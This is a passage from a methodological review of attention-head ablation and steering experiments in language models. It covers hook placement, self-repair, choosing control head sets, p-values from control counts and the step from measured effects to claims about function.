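Attention masking stops a head from reading chosen tokens but leaves the rest of the head running. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) sets the match scores of those tokens to the lowest number the computer can represent. Softmax then gives them zero weight and raises the other weights so that they still sum to one. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "keys", 0.3 to "The" and 0.1 to "to", masking "keys" changes the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. Masking therefore also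 increases what the head reads from the remaining words, in this case by a factor of 2.5. When nearly all the remaining weight is on an attention sink with a short value vector, the effect is close to zero ablation.

Other methods change the whole attention pattern or hold it fixed. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives equal weight to every token up to the current one, so the head copies their average. The paper calls this mean ablation, although it averages over tokens in one prompt rather than over the head's outputs on many prompts.

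*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses pattern-preserving ablation. The researchers run the intact model and record every head's attention weights, then ablate a head in a second run while keeping those weights fixed. The ablation can then change what later heads copy, but not where they attend. In their experiments, results were similar to those from setting the head's output to zero.

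### Why the head must go before the output projection

All of these replacements have to happen before the layer mixes its heads. In GPT-2 small, the input to the output projection is a vector of 768 numbers, 64 from each of the layer's twelve heads. The projection computes 768 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all 768 inputs.

Since the input and the output have the same length, code that zeroes the first 64 numbers of the output runs without an error. But those 64 numbers contain contributions from all twelve heads, and the first head's contribution to the other 704 numbers is still there. A layer with two heads that each produce a single number shows the difference. Let the heads' outputs be z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and let the projection compute

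first number = z₁ + 2z₂ = 5

second number = z₁ − z₂ = 2

Setting z₁ to zero before the projection gives (2, −1), which is the second head's contribution. Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives (0, 2). This removes the second head's contribution of 2 to the first number and keeps the first head's contribution of 3 to the second number.

Juli Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* The program attached a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a network's activations as it runs, to the output of the whole attention module. The correct hook intercepts the input to the output projection. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under each hook did not overlap. In DistilGPT2,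 a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap.

Huang's code checks for the mistake by confirming that the hook zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and leaves all other slices unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output.

### Huang's test of GPT-2 small

The rest of Huang's study closely follows the last three steps of the experiment, although it is a small single-author preprint and doesn't use minimal pairs. Its prompts contain four random common words followed by the first three again, as in "lamp river coat stone. lamp river coat", and the model should continue with the fourth word. Huang zeroed each head alone and ranked the heads by how much this lowered the log-probability of the correct word. She used 100 prompts to choose the top five heads and another 100 to test them.

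Using log-probability matters because an ablation can damage the model without changing its accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but the average log-probability was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. The correct word could therefore become much less likely and still be the most likely one. On the off-target task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, accuracy was already 0%, so an ablation could not lower it. The log-probability was −7.44, equivalent to about 0.06%, and could still rise or fall.

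Accuracy can exaggerate small effects too. If the logit difference falls from 6 to 1, the correct word still has the higher logit, but a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend including at least one continuous measure, such as the logit difference or the log-probability. They warn that probability also distorts the comparison, because the same change in logits shifts it much more near the point where the answer changes.

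On the held-out prompts, zeroing one of Huang's five heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), which reduces the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind reached 0.412, so the p-value was 0.001 for both comparisons. The order of the heads was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data.

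Huang ablated the five heads one at a time, so these numbers are averages of single-head effects and don't measure the heads' joint effect. For the same reason, the ranking could have missed redundant heads. The study used only zero ablation, so unnatural activations could have caused part of the damage.

The result is good evidence that these heads matter on this task, but much weaker evidence about what they do. Three of them are in the first layer. An induction head needs information about which token came before each earlier position, and a first-layer head can't yet read this from the residual stream, so these three are not induction heads, though they could supply information to one. The correct word is also always four tokens back, so a head that attends to a fixed distance could copy it without matching any words. A panel of varied prompts would rule this out.

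Huang then tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. The average drop in log-probability was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, compared with a difference of 0.011 nats for random sets (p = 0.078). Since the drop on copying was 0.412 nats, zeroing a selected head also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Huang had committed to running the experiment once more with 500 examples per task and reporting the outcome either way. In that run, the heads again had a larger effect on copying than both types of control, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

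In DistilGPT2, the heads chosen by the same procedure did pass the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, the study supports the claim that these five heads affect copying more than most heads do, but not the claim that they are specialised for it. Arithmetic is a poor comparison because a model that never gets the answer right has no arithmetic ability for ablation to damage.

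### Self-repair

Even a correctly placed ablation measures a head's importance only after the rest of the model has responded to its removal. Later components often change in ways that partly restore the original answer, an effect researchers call self-repair. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, researchers removed the heads that normally promote the correct name and found that other heads promoted it instead.

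McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They separated the direct effect, which is what a layer adds to the answer's logit, from the total effect, which is how much the logit changes once later layers have responded. If later layers depended on the ablated one, the total effect should have been at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

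Two changes accounted for the difference. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues' model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training. The earlier study had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

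Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models had positive self-repair on average, but it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

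Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor S′ is usually smaller, which magnifies everything that remains. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3, while a logit difference of 4 rises by only 0.08, which is another reason to measure differences.

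Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens it helped most. Resample ablation shortened the residual stream on 90.66% of those tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and zero ablation on all of them. Across many layers and models, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as rough.

Another part of self-repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose one head adds 1 logit to the correct word, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can do this as well. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's indirect object task to two heads that normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict.

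### A backup or a counterweight

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the components that seem to repair the damage were opposing the removed signal all along. They call these components counterweights. Their evidence comes from varying the strength of an intervention. A backup that switches on after a loss should contribute about the same amount until the signal falls below some level, and then suddenly more. A counterweight's contribution E should change steadily with the dose λ:

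E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the disturbed signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

They tested this on true and false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they disturbed one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict, and measured how later neurons and other directions responded. Of the 81 directions the disturbance could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

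This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. It is less conclusive about self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and tested a narrow task. As they acknowledge, testing doses between the fitted points can show that the response is smooth, but not that it must be linear.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. They zeroed heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task, and split the outcome as

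remaining damage = lost direct contribution − reduced suppression − response of other components − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression by known copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and rescaling for the rest. The 0.51 is the net change across all other components, so it could include further counterweights and doesn't settle the disagreement of Ahmad and colleagues with Rushing and Nanda.

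The amount of repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits in total. In the model with 410 million parameters, the repair was about 0.55 logits, so the final logit difference was slightly higher than before the removal. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The smaller model repaired more partly because it had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model.

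### What a null result can mean

An ablation with no effect is therefore ambiguous. The model may not use the head, or it may use the head and compensate when it is missing. In Gupta and colleagues' smallest model, the retrieval heads directly supply half a logit when the model is intact, but a researcher who looked only at the final logit difference would conclude that they do nothing useful. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head should count as important if the model fully compensates for its loss. The answer depends on whether the claim is that the behaviour requires the head, which is false, or that the head contributes to the behaviour in normal use, which is true.

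Researchers can also use self-repair to explain away a small ablation effect without testing for it. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ablated six heads selected by its own score, which lowered F1 (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) by at most 0.014. The researchers suggest that other components compensated, but leave testing this to future work. Without that test, the small effect is equally consistent with the score having selected heads that don't matter much.

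To test whether later components compensate for an ablated head, researchers can hold those components at their original outputs during the ablation. If damage appears only then, the components were compensating. Gupta and colleagues held fixed selected heads that responded to the ablation, and used heads with little response as a control. The responding heads reduced the damage at every model size. If the damage remains small with all later components fixed, the ablated head has little direct effect on the answer. It could still matter indirectly, because fixing the later components also blocks any information they would have received from it.

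## Random, matched and low-ranked control heads

If ablating k selected heads reduces performance, the behaviour may depend on those heads in particular. Performance may also fall because removing any k heads harms the model, because the selected heads came from a layer that every task relies on, or because they were unusually active. A control set tests one of these alternative explanations by applying the same intervention to k other heads.

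| Control | How to draw it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | k heads from any layer, outside the selected set | Removing any k heads does this much damage |
| Layer-matched | As many heads from each layer as the selected set has there | These layers are sensitive |
| Activity-matched | Heads from the same layers with similar output size or attention | Removing any heads this active does this much damage |
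| Low-ranked | k heads from the bottom of the ranking | The score is unrelated to how much a head matters |

An invented example shows how much the choice of control heads matters. Suppose a model has 100 heads. Fifty are active, and each adds 0.2 to the logit difference on every task. The other fifty do nothing. The experimenter ranks heads by the size of their output, which puts all the active heads above the inert ones, and ablates the top ten. This lowers the logit difference by 2.0.

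| Ten control heads | Average drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| From the bottom of the ranking | 0.0 |
| At random from the other 90 | 0.9 |
| From the other 40 active heads | 2.0 |

The selected heads do far more damage than the low-ranked controls and more than twice as much as the random ones. Only the activity-matched control shows that they do about as much damage as any other ten similarly active heads.

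### Why low-ranked heads are an easy comparison

When a score tracks general importance, the lowest-ranked heads may be inert. If the top-ranked heads have a larger effect than these, that then shows only that the score ranks heads sensibly, which would also be true of a score unrelated to the function under study. Random heads are a harder comparison because some of them matter.

Heads that rank low on a differential score are not always inert. A low-ranked control set could include heads that only mark where the subject is, for example, and intervening on it could do as much damage as intervening on the selected set. The experimenter should therefore check how active the low-ranked heads are before interpreting the result.

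Signed scores also complicate the use of low-ranked heads as controls. If a high score means that a head pushes towards the correct answer, the lowest-ranked heads push towards the wrong one, and ablating them improves performance. This widens the gap between the effects of ablating the selected heads and ablating the controls, without making the selected heads any more important. Using heads with scores near zero as controls avoids this problem.

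Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combined a low-ranked control with layer matching. They gave Llama-3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model completed the third sequence correctly 95% of the time after seeing two examples. To find heads that represent a token's role in the pattern, they built two contexts in which the same token plays different roles. They then copied one head's output from the second context into the first and computed

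score = D(after copying) − D(before copying)

where D is the logit of the answer that the copied role calls for, minus the logit of the original answer. A head that carries the role moves the model towards the new answer and scores high.

In the ablation experiments, the control for a selected head was the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. Because both heads are in the same layer, it is hard to attribute the damage from ablating the selected head to its layer. But the control head may do little on any task, so a random head from the same layer would have been a stricter comparison.

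### Matching the layers

Ablations do more damage in some layers than in others, so a set of heads concentrated in a few sensitive layers can have a larger effect than random heads for that reason alone. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating layer-matched heads did almost twice as much damage as ablating heads drawn from the whole model.

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) played audio language models a recording of six people speaking in turn and asked for a description of what one of them talked about. To steer the model toward one speaker, Das added a constant to the chosen heads' match scores for that speaker's segment and subtracted it from their scores for the other five. Das then counted how often the model described that speaker. Picking a speaker at random would succeed on 16.7% of trials.

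In the Ultravox model, Das selected the 100 heads that directed the largest share of their audio attention to the segment in question. Steering these heads succeeded on 99.0% of trials, compared with an average of 25.0% for ten layer-matched control sets. Das also drew two control sets from the same range of layers without matching the number of heads in each layer. Steering these succeeded on 45.3% and 52.7% of trials, and both rates were higher than those of eight of the ten layer-matched sets. A control therefore needs to match more than the approximate depth of the heads.

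Das also ranked the Ultravox heads by the raw amount of attention they gave to the segment, and the top 100 steered the model successfully on only 1.7% of trials. Although this rate is lower than that of the random sets, Das makes no claim about whether the ranking does worse than chance, because the two groups came from mostly different layers. The top 100 heads were in layer 6 on average, while the random heads were in layer 23, and 84 of the 100 came from layers that the random sets never sampled.

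Sometimes a layer has too few unselected heads to form a matched control set. If 20 of a layer's 32 heads are selected, only 12 remain, so a control set of 20 heads from that layer must include at least eight selected heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, uses layer-matched controls that overlap with the selected heads when a layer has too few others. The overlap makes the test conservative, because the control set will reproduce part of the selected set's effect.

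Small sets of heads have few possible layer-matched controls. A single head in GPT-2 small has only eleven. Even if intervening on it does more damage than intervening on any of the eleven, a head picked at random from that layer would do the same one time in twelve (8.3%).

### Matching what the heads do

Two heads in the same layer can still differ greatly in how much they write and where they attend. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) matched their controls on these properties too. They studied the indirect object task early in training, when Pythia models temporarily prefer the giver, whose name appears twice in the prompt, to the receiver.

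Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that cause this mistake. They replaced the output of each head in turn and kept the heads whose replacement made the correct name more likely and increased its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In the released 160-million-parameter model, 21 of the 144 heads met these criteria. They then replaced the outputs of all 21 with averages from prompts without a repeated name and measured the effect on new prompts. Here a successful intervention raises the logit difference, because the selected heads contribute to the mistake.

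For each selected head, they ranked the other heads in its layer by similarity on six features:

- attention from the last position to the first mention of the repeated name
- attention to the second mention
- attention to the correct name
- the size of the head's output
- how strongly the output promotes the repeated name
- how much the information that the head reads at the first mention depends on which name is there

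They put the features on a common scale within each layer, measured the distance between heads, and used the closest matches to build 200 control sets.

Replacing the 21 selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing each of the 200 control sets changed it by between −0.023 and 0.056. So heads that attend to names and write large outputs don't generally have this effect. The researchers also tested a second model with the same architecture because it has more frequent checkpoints. But in that model, the selected heads raised the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control set raised it by 0.316. On the stricter measure, which includes the third name, the selected heads scored 0.240 and the best control set scored 0.250.

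These matched controls are a stricter test than random heads, but they have two weaknesses. First, close matches may not exist. Four of the selected heads in the released model are in the same layer, which leaves eight others to choose from, and even the nearest of those could be quite different. Second, all 21 heads that passed the screen were selected, so every control head in that model had failed it. In this respect the controls resemble low-ranked heads. The experiment shows that the six matched features cannot explain the effect, but part of the gap between selected and control heads exists because the screen had already removed the heads most likely to close it from the control pool.

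### Counting the control sets that do as well

A p-value for this comparison needs only a count. Suppose that the experimenter draws R control sets, and that b of them have an effect at least as large as the selected set's. Then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

This is the formula from the dead salmon test, with control sets in place of random networks. If the selected set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/(R + 1). Adding one to b counts the selected set itself and keeps p above zero.

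With 20 control sets, as with 20 random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. If one control set matches the selected set's result, p is 2/21, or 0.095. This limit becomes serious when a study tests several selected sets and has to correct for multiple tests. Holm's method, a common correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

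| Control sets | Smallest possible p | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.119 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

A study with twelve selected sets therefore needs at least 239 controls for its best result to reach the 5% level. Ablations in small models take little enough compute for this to be practical, and Huang used 1,000 sets of each kind.

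The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap between the selected heads and the controls. On the ordinary logit difference, Dahiya and Blondin's selected heads beat all 200 control sets in both models, so p is 1/201, or 0.005, in each. But the best control set reached 5% of the selected heads' effect in one model and 99% in the other. With few controls, p can stay high even when the gap is large. Das's hundred heads steered successfully on 99.0% of trials and the best of ten layer-matched sets on 66.3%, yet p cannot be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. It is best to report the selected set's effect and the full range of the controls' effects along with p.

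### Why more prompts do not replace more control sets

Many studies draw one control set, measure it on hundreds of prompts, and compute a confidence interval by resampling the prompts. A narrow interval means only that the selected set would probably beat this particular control set again on similar prompts; another control set might give a very different result.

Let μ be the average effect of all possible control sets, A(s) the amount by which set s differs from that average, and E(s, x) the further variation from prompt to prompt. Then

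effect of set s on prompt x = μ + A(s) + E(s, x)

If the experimenter draws one set and averages over N prompts, the variance of the result is

Var(A) + Var(E) / N

Resampling the prompts estimates only the second term. Adding prompts shrinks that term towards zero but leaves Var(A) unchanged. Estimating Var(A) requires more control sets.

Das tested 29 of the selected Ultravox heads, which steered the model successfully on 38.3% of trials. Five layer-matched sets of 29 heads succeeded on 65.0%, 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5% and 38.3%. The selected heads did 37.5 percentage points better than the second set but 26.7 points worse than the first, so an experimenter who drew only one control set could have reached either conclusion. Two of the five controls did at least as well as the selected heads, so p is 3/6, or 0.5. The control sets' success rates have a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the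 120 trials behind each figure were independent, the number of trials would account for a standard error of only about 4 points.

The spread is hard to predict. In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five control sets of 34 heads all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%, well below the 27.5% for the selected subset. Enlarging the sets to 71 heads in Ultravox cut the range from 64 points to 26, while enlarging them to 66 heads in Qwen2-Audio widened it from 2.5 points to 16. An experimenter therefore has to measure the spread each time. The choice of control set hardly matters when the effect is many times larger than the spread.

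Ablation controls can also vary because a few heads matter to many tasks. A random set of five heads has about a 0.5% chance of including the universal head that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. If a study used twenty such sets, all of them would miss that head about nine times out of ten, and the controls would look harmless even though an occasional set of five does enormous damage.

### Controls from inside the selected set

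Controls usually exclude the selected heads, but they shouldn't when the claim is about why some of those heads work better than others. Das asked whether audio models track speakers with heads inherited from text models. In Qwen2-Audio, 66 of the top 100 heads were also in the top 100 of a related text-only model on a written version of the task. Steering with those 66 alone succeeded on 97.5% of trials, compared with at most 23.3% for five layer-matched sets from outside the audio model's top 100.

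The outside controls show that the 66 inherited heads are better than other heads in their layers, but the inside controls give only weak evidence that being shared with the text model makes a difference. The inside controls were three random sets of 66 heads from the same hundred. They succeeded on between 91.7% and 95.8% of trials, so almost any two-thirds of the selected heads would be enough. A subset with no special property would score above or below all three random sets half the time.

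Das contrasts this result with *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which kept four named heads out of 192 in a six-layer slice of a text model and set the other 188 to zero. Performance fell to chance on every task, and the paper concluded that the computation is spread over many heads. Das left all the other heads running, so the two results are compatible. The zeroing test is also harsh, since most sets of four heads would probably fail it. The failure shows the four heads are not enough on their own, but they may still matter more than others.

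### An audit of visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied many of these controls to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers have looked for the heads these models use to find the relevant part of an image. *Gaze Heads* (2026) tested its heads by steering them, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) by masking their attention. Each paper compared its heads with a single random set.

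Kadir and Sonntag showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to it. They varied three parts of this score:

- The question identified the picture by its position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by its content ("Find the truck.").
- They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the answer as the model generated it.
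- The pictures were comic panels or photographs.

This gives twelve scores, each used to select the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's heads. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of these heads, so each ranking was very stable. But two scores that differed only in the tokens from which attention was read typically shared just 49, and two that differed only in the type of question shared 55. Changing the pictures had much less effect, leaving 84 heads in common.

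They then tested every set in two ways. In the necessity test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image while the model answered a four-way question about what a photograph shows. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, then subtracted the fall when the photograph was irrelevant to the question. In the steering test, they forced the heads to attend to one of four photographs in a grid. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct photograph, minus its probability when the heads attend to a wrong one.

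The table gives results for four of the twelve sets. The control columns show averages over 250 layer-matched sets for the necessity test in the first two rows, and over 20 sets everywhere else.

| Question, source of attention, pictures | Necessity | Controls | p | Steering | Controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, question words, photographs | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 |
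| Content, question words, comics | 0.116 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 |
| Content, last token, comics | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.38 | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 |
| Position, last token, comics | −0.009 | −0.002 | 1.00 | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 |

On necessity, the first two sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above their controls. They were the only two to pass Holm's correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.048. The other ten sets could not have passed, because Kadir and Sonntag drew only 20 controls for each. Five of those ten beat all their controls, so their failure to pass is not evidence that they are no better than random. None of the four sets chosen from the last token's attention beat all its controls.

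The large distances from the controls are partly to be expected, because the intervention removes only attention to the image, and the selected heads gave the image three to six times as much attention as the layer-matched heads did. Kadir and Sonntag therefore tested another 20 control sets for each selected set, matched roughly on attention to the image as well as on layer. The first two selected sets beat all of these too. They also tested the 100 heads with the most attention to the image in the whole model. Those scored −0.002, so the effect is not a general property of heads that attend to images.

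General damage is another possible explanation. The irrelevant-photograph condition was meant to correct for it, but the model was already close to guessing there, so its performance could not fall much further. Kadir and Sonntag therefore tried head sets that should be disruptive, including all the heads in three neighbouring layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None scored above 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected set in the same experiment.

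A further necessity test shows why the size of an effect matters as well as its rank. The heads could attend to every photograph in a grid except one, and the score compared the effect of hiding the correct photograph with that of hiding another. The highest possible score was 0.716, and the two sets that did best on the first necessity test scored 0.381 and 0.333. Two of the sets chosen from the last token's attention scored 0.004 and 0.001, yet each beat all 100 of its controls because the controls scored close to zero. Each had a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 controls, but the effects are negligible.

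No selected set steered clearly better than its layer-matched controls. Individual control sets had steering scores from −0.34 to 0.84, although their average was often close to zero. Sets drawn from any layer varied almost as much. A study that used only one random set could therefore have found that the selected heads steer far better or far worse than random heads.

Averaging over the controls can also mislead. In the second row of the table, the selected heads scored 0.173, while the 20 control sets averaged −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.176 to 0.003. The selected heads' score is outside that interval, but two of the 20 control sets scored at least as high, which gives p = 3/21, or 0.14. The interval shows the uncertainty in the average control score, and it narrows as more control sets are added. Judging whether the selected heads are unusual requires comparing their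 score with the individual control scores.

In another part of the audit, which used eleven other tasks, a set of 20 selected heads had a steering score of 0.139 and one layer-matched random set had 0.102. Across 880 test items, the difference had a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. This is strong evidence that the selected set steers better than that random set. But the p-value reflects only variation between items, so it doesn't show how many other random sets would have done better than the selected one.

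The result for steering may depend on its strength. Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the match scores for the chosen photograph and subtracted 10,000 from those for the rest of the image, which forces a head to ignore everything else. In a pilot with an adjustment of 3, the first two sets in the table scored 0.789 and 0.869, while their five random control sets averaged 0.204 and −0.103 respectively. Even this smaller adjustment multiplies attention to the chosen photograph, relative to the other three, by about 400. Both selected sets beat all five of their controls, but with only five controls p cannot go below 0.167. The pilot suggests that extreme steering hides a real difference between heads, but it needs to be repeated with more control sets.

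### When every set gets its own best edit

These two studies steered every set of heads with the same fixed change. Other studies learn the change from data, which can put the controls at a disadvantage unrelated to the heads' function. Wang and Veitch showed this with the 16 heads in Alpaca-7B whose outputs best separated true from false answers.

They began with a simple edit from earlier work. For each of the 16 selected heads, they took the difference between its average output on true answers and its average output on false ones, scaled it, and added a multiple of it to the head's output while the model wrote. They repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads produced much more truthful and informative answers than editing the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the standards of most steering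 studies, this would count as strong evidence that the model represents truthfulness in the 16 selected heads.

But the comparison with random heads was unfair because the same activations determined both which heads to select and which direction to push them in. A head whose outputs do not separate true from false answers gets a direction that is mostly noise, so the random heads may have failed because they received poor edits.

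Wang and Veitch therefore trained a separate edit for each set. They used pairs of true and false answers to the same question and adjusted the edit to make the true answer more probable relative to the false one, up to a limit. The edit adds this vector to the layer's output:

(a · z) × O · b

Here z is the joined output of all the heads in the layer, and O is the output projection. Training sets the vectors a and b. The vector b gives the direction of the push and is zero for every head outside the chosen set, and a determines how strong the push is at each token.

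With these edits, the selected heads largely lost their advantage over random ones, as the first section described. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each worked as well as training across all the heads, though none of the five was good at separating true from false answers. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote.

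The formula restricts b, but not a, to the chosen heads, so the strength of the push can depend on the output of every head in the layer. This helps explain why random heads do so well, since a random head may only provide a route into the residual stream for information from other heads. This possibility supports Wang and Veitch's conclusion that a successful edit at some location is poor evidence that the model represents the behaviour there. It also means the single-head result doesn't show that each of those five heads can detect truthful answers.

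A steering study that learns its edits should therefore train one for each control set, with the same data and the same amount of optimisation. If the controls then do as well as the selected heads, the edit's success is not evidence of where the behaviour is located. Steering with a fixed change to the attention avoids this unfairness, and it sometimes separates selected heads from controls, as it did for Das's hundred heads in Ultravox. Even there, the change was broader than intended. At the lowest strength Das found fully effective, only 17% of the attention that the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. The rest came from the written prompt and the attention sink, so part of the effect may be due to the heads attending less to those.

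Wang and Veitch did not ablate any heads, so their result does not show whether the 16 selected heads are necessary for truthful answers. Ablation cannot add a trained signal to the model, so it removes the main reason random heads did so well in their experiment. Steering and ablation can also give different results. In the first row of the audit's table, steering with the 100 heads worked no better than steering with random heads, but blocking their attention to the image did far more damage than doing the same to 250 control sets.

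Ablation should also treat control heads and selected heads equally. In mean ablation, each control head needs its own average, computed over the same reference prompts as for the selected heads. In optimal ablation, each control set needs its own optimised constants. If only the selected heads received them, ablating the controls would do extra damage by creating unnatural activations, and ablating an important set of heads could appear no more harmful than ablating a random set.

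## From a measured effect to a claim about function

If ablating the selected heads lowers performance on held-out prompts more than ablating any matched control set does, the behaviour depends more on those heads than on comparable ones. Researchers usually want to go further and give the heads a name such as "agreement heads", which can stand for any of five claims.

| Claim about the heads | Evidence for it | Extra premise |
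|---|---|---|
| They matter for the task | Ablating them does more damage than ablating controls | The damage comes from the missing signal, not from unnatural activations |
| They matter more for this task than for others | Other tasks suffer less | The model can do the other tasks, and the measure would register damage to them |
| They suffice for it | The behaviour survives with only these heads active, or appears when their output is added | Other heads would not do as well |
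| They carry a particular content | Moving their output to another prompt changes the answer as that content predicts | Moving output that lacks the content does not have the same effect |
| They carry out a particular computation | A stated rule predicts what they do on new inputs | No simpler rule predicts it equally well |

To test whether a set of heads carries the subject's number, a researcher could copy the heads' output from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet" and check whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Even if it does, an earlier head may have found the subject, and the selected heads may only pass on the subject's number. To show that the selected heads find the subject themselves, the researcher would need a rule that predicts where they attend, and new sentences to test it on.

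The evidence for a component can support a later claim in the table without supporting an earlier one. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B personas that agree with the user out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They looked for directions in the residual stream that distinguish each persona from a neutral one. Adding eight such directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the approval-seeking persona's effect, so the directions were almost sufficient for the behaviour. They were hardly necessary, because removing that persona's directions from its own run had an effect of only 0.008, on a scale where 1 is the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

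### Off-target tasks and selectivity

The usual way to test the second claim is to repeat the ablation on off-target tasks. Quirke summarises the comparison with his selectivity score, which is the damage on the target task minus the largest damage on any off-target task. If ablating a set of heads does 0.5 nats of damage on arithmetic, 0.3 on dates and 0.1 on capital cities, its selectivity for arithmetic is 0.2 nats. A good reason to subtract the largest damage rather than the average is that an average could hide severe damage on one task. But the score then depends heavily on the choice of off-target tasks. Adding another can lower the score but never raise it.

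Quirke applied this score to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. He used five families of short computations: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. He added a sixth family, factual questions, for comparison. Each family had 25 prompts. For each of the 18 combinations of model and family, he used the selectivity ranking to choose five heads and zeroed them together. He judged 13 of these sets cleanly selective, two selective but with wider damage, and three not selective. Two of the 13 were for factual questions, so 11 of the 15 computation sets were cleanly selective.

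| Model and task | Damage to target (nats) | Largest damage elsewhere | Selectivity | Quirke's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | Clean |
| Llama, digits | 0.545 | 0.014 | 0.531 | Clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | Clean |
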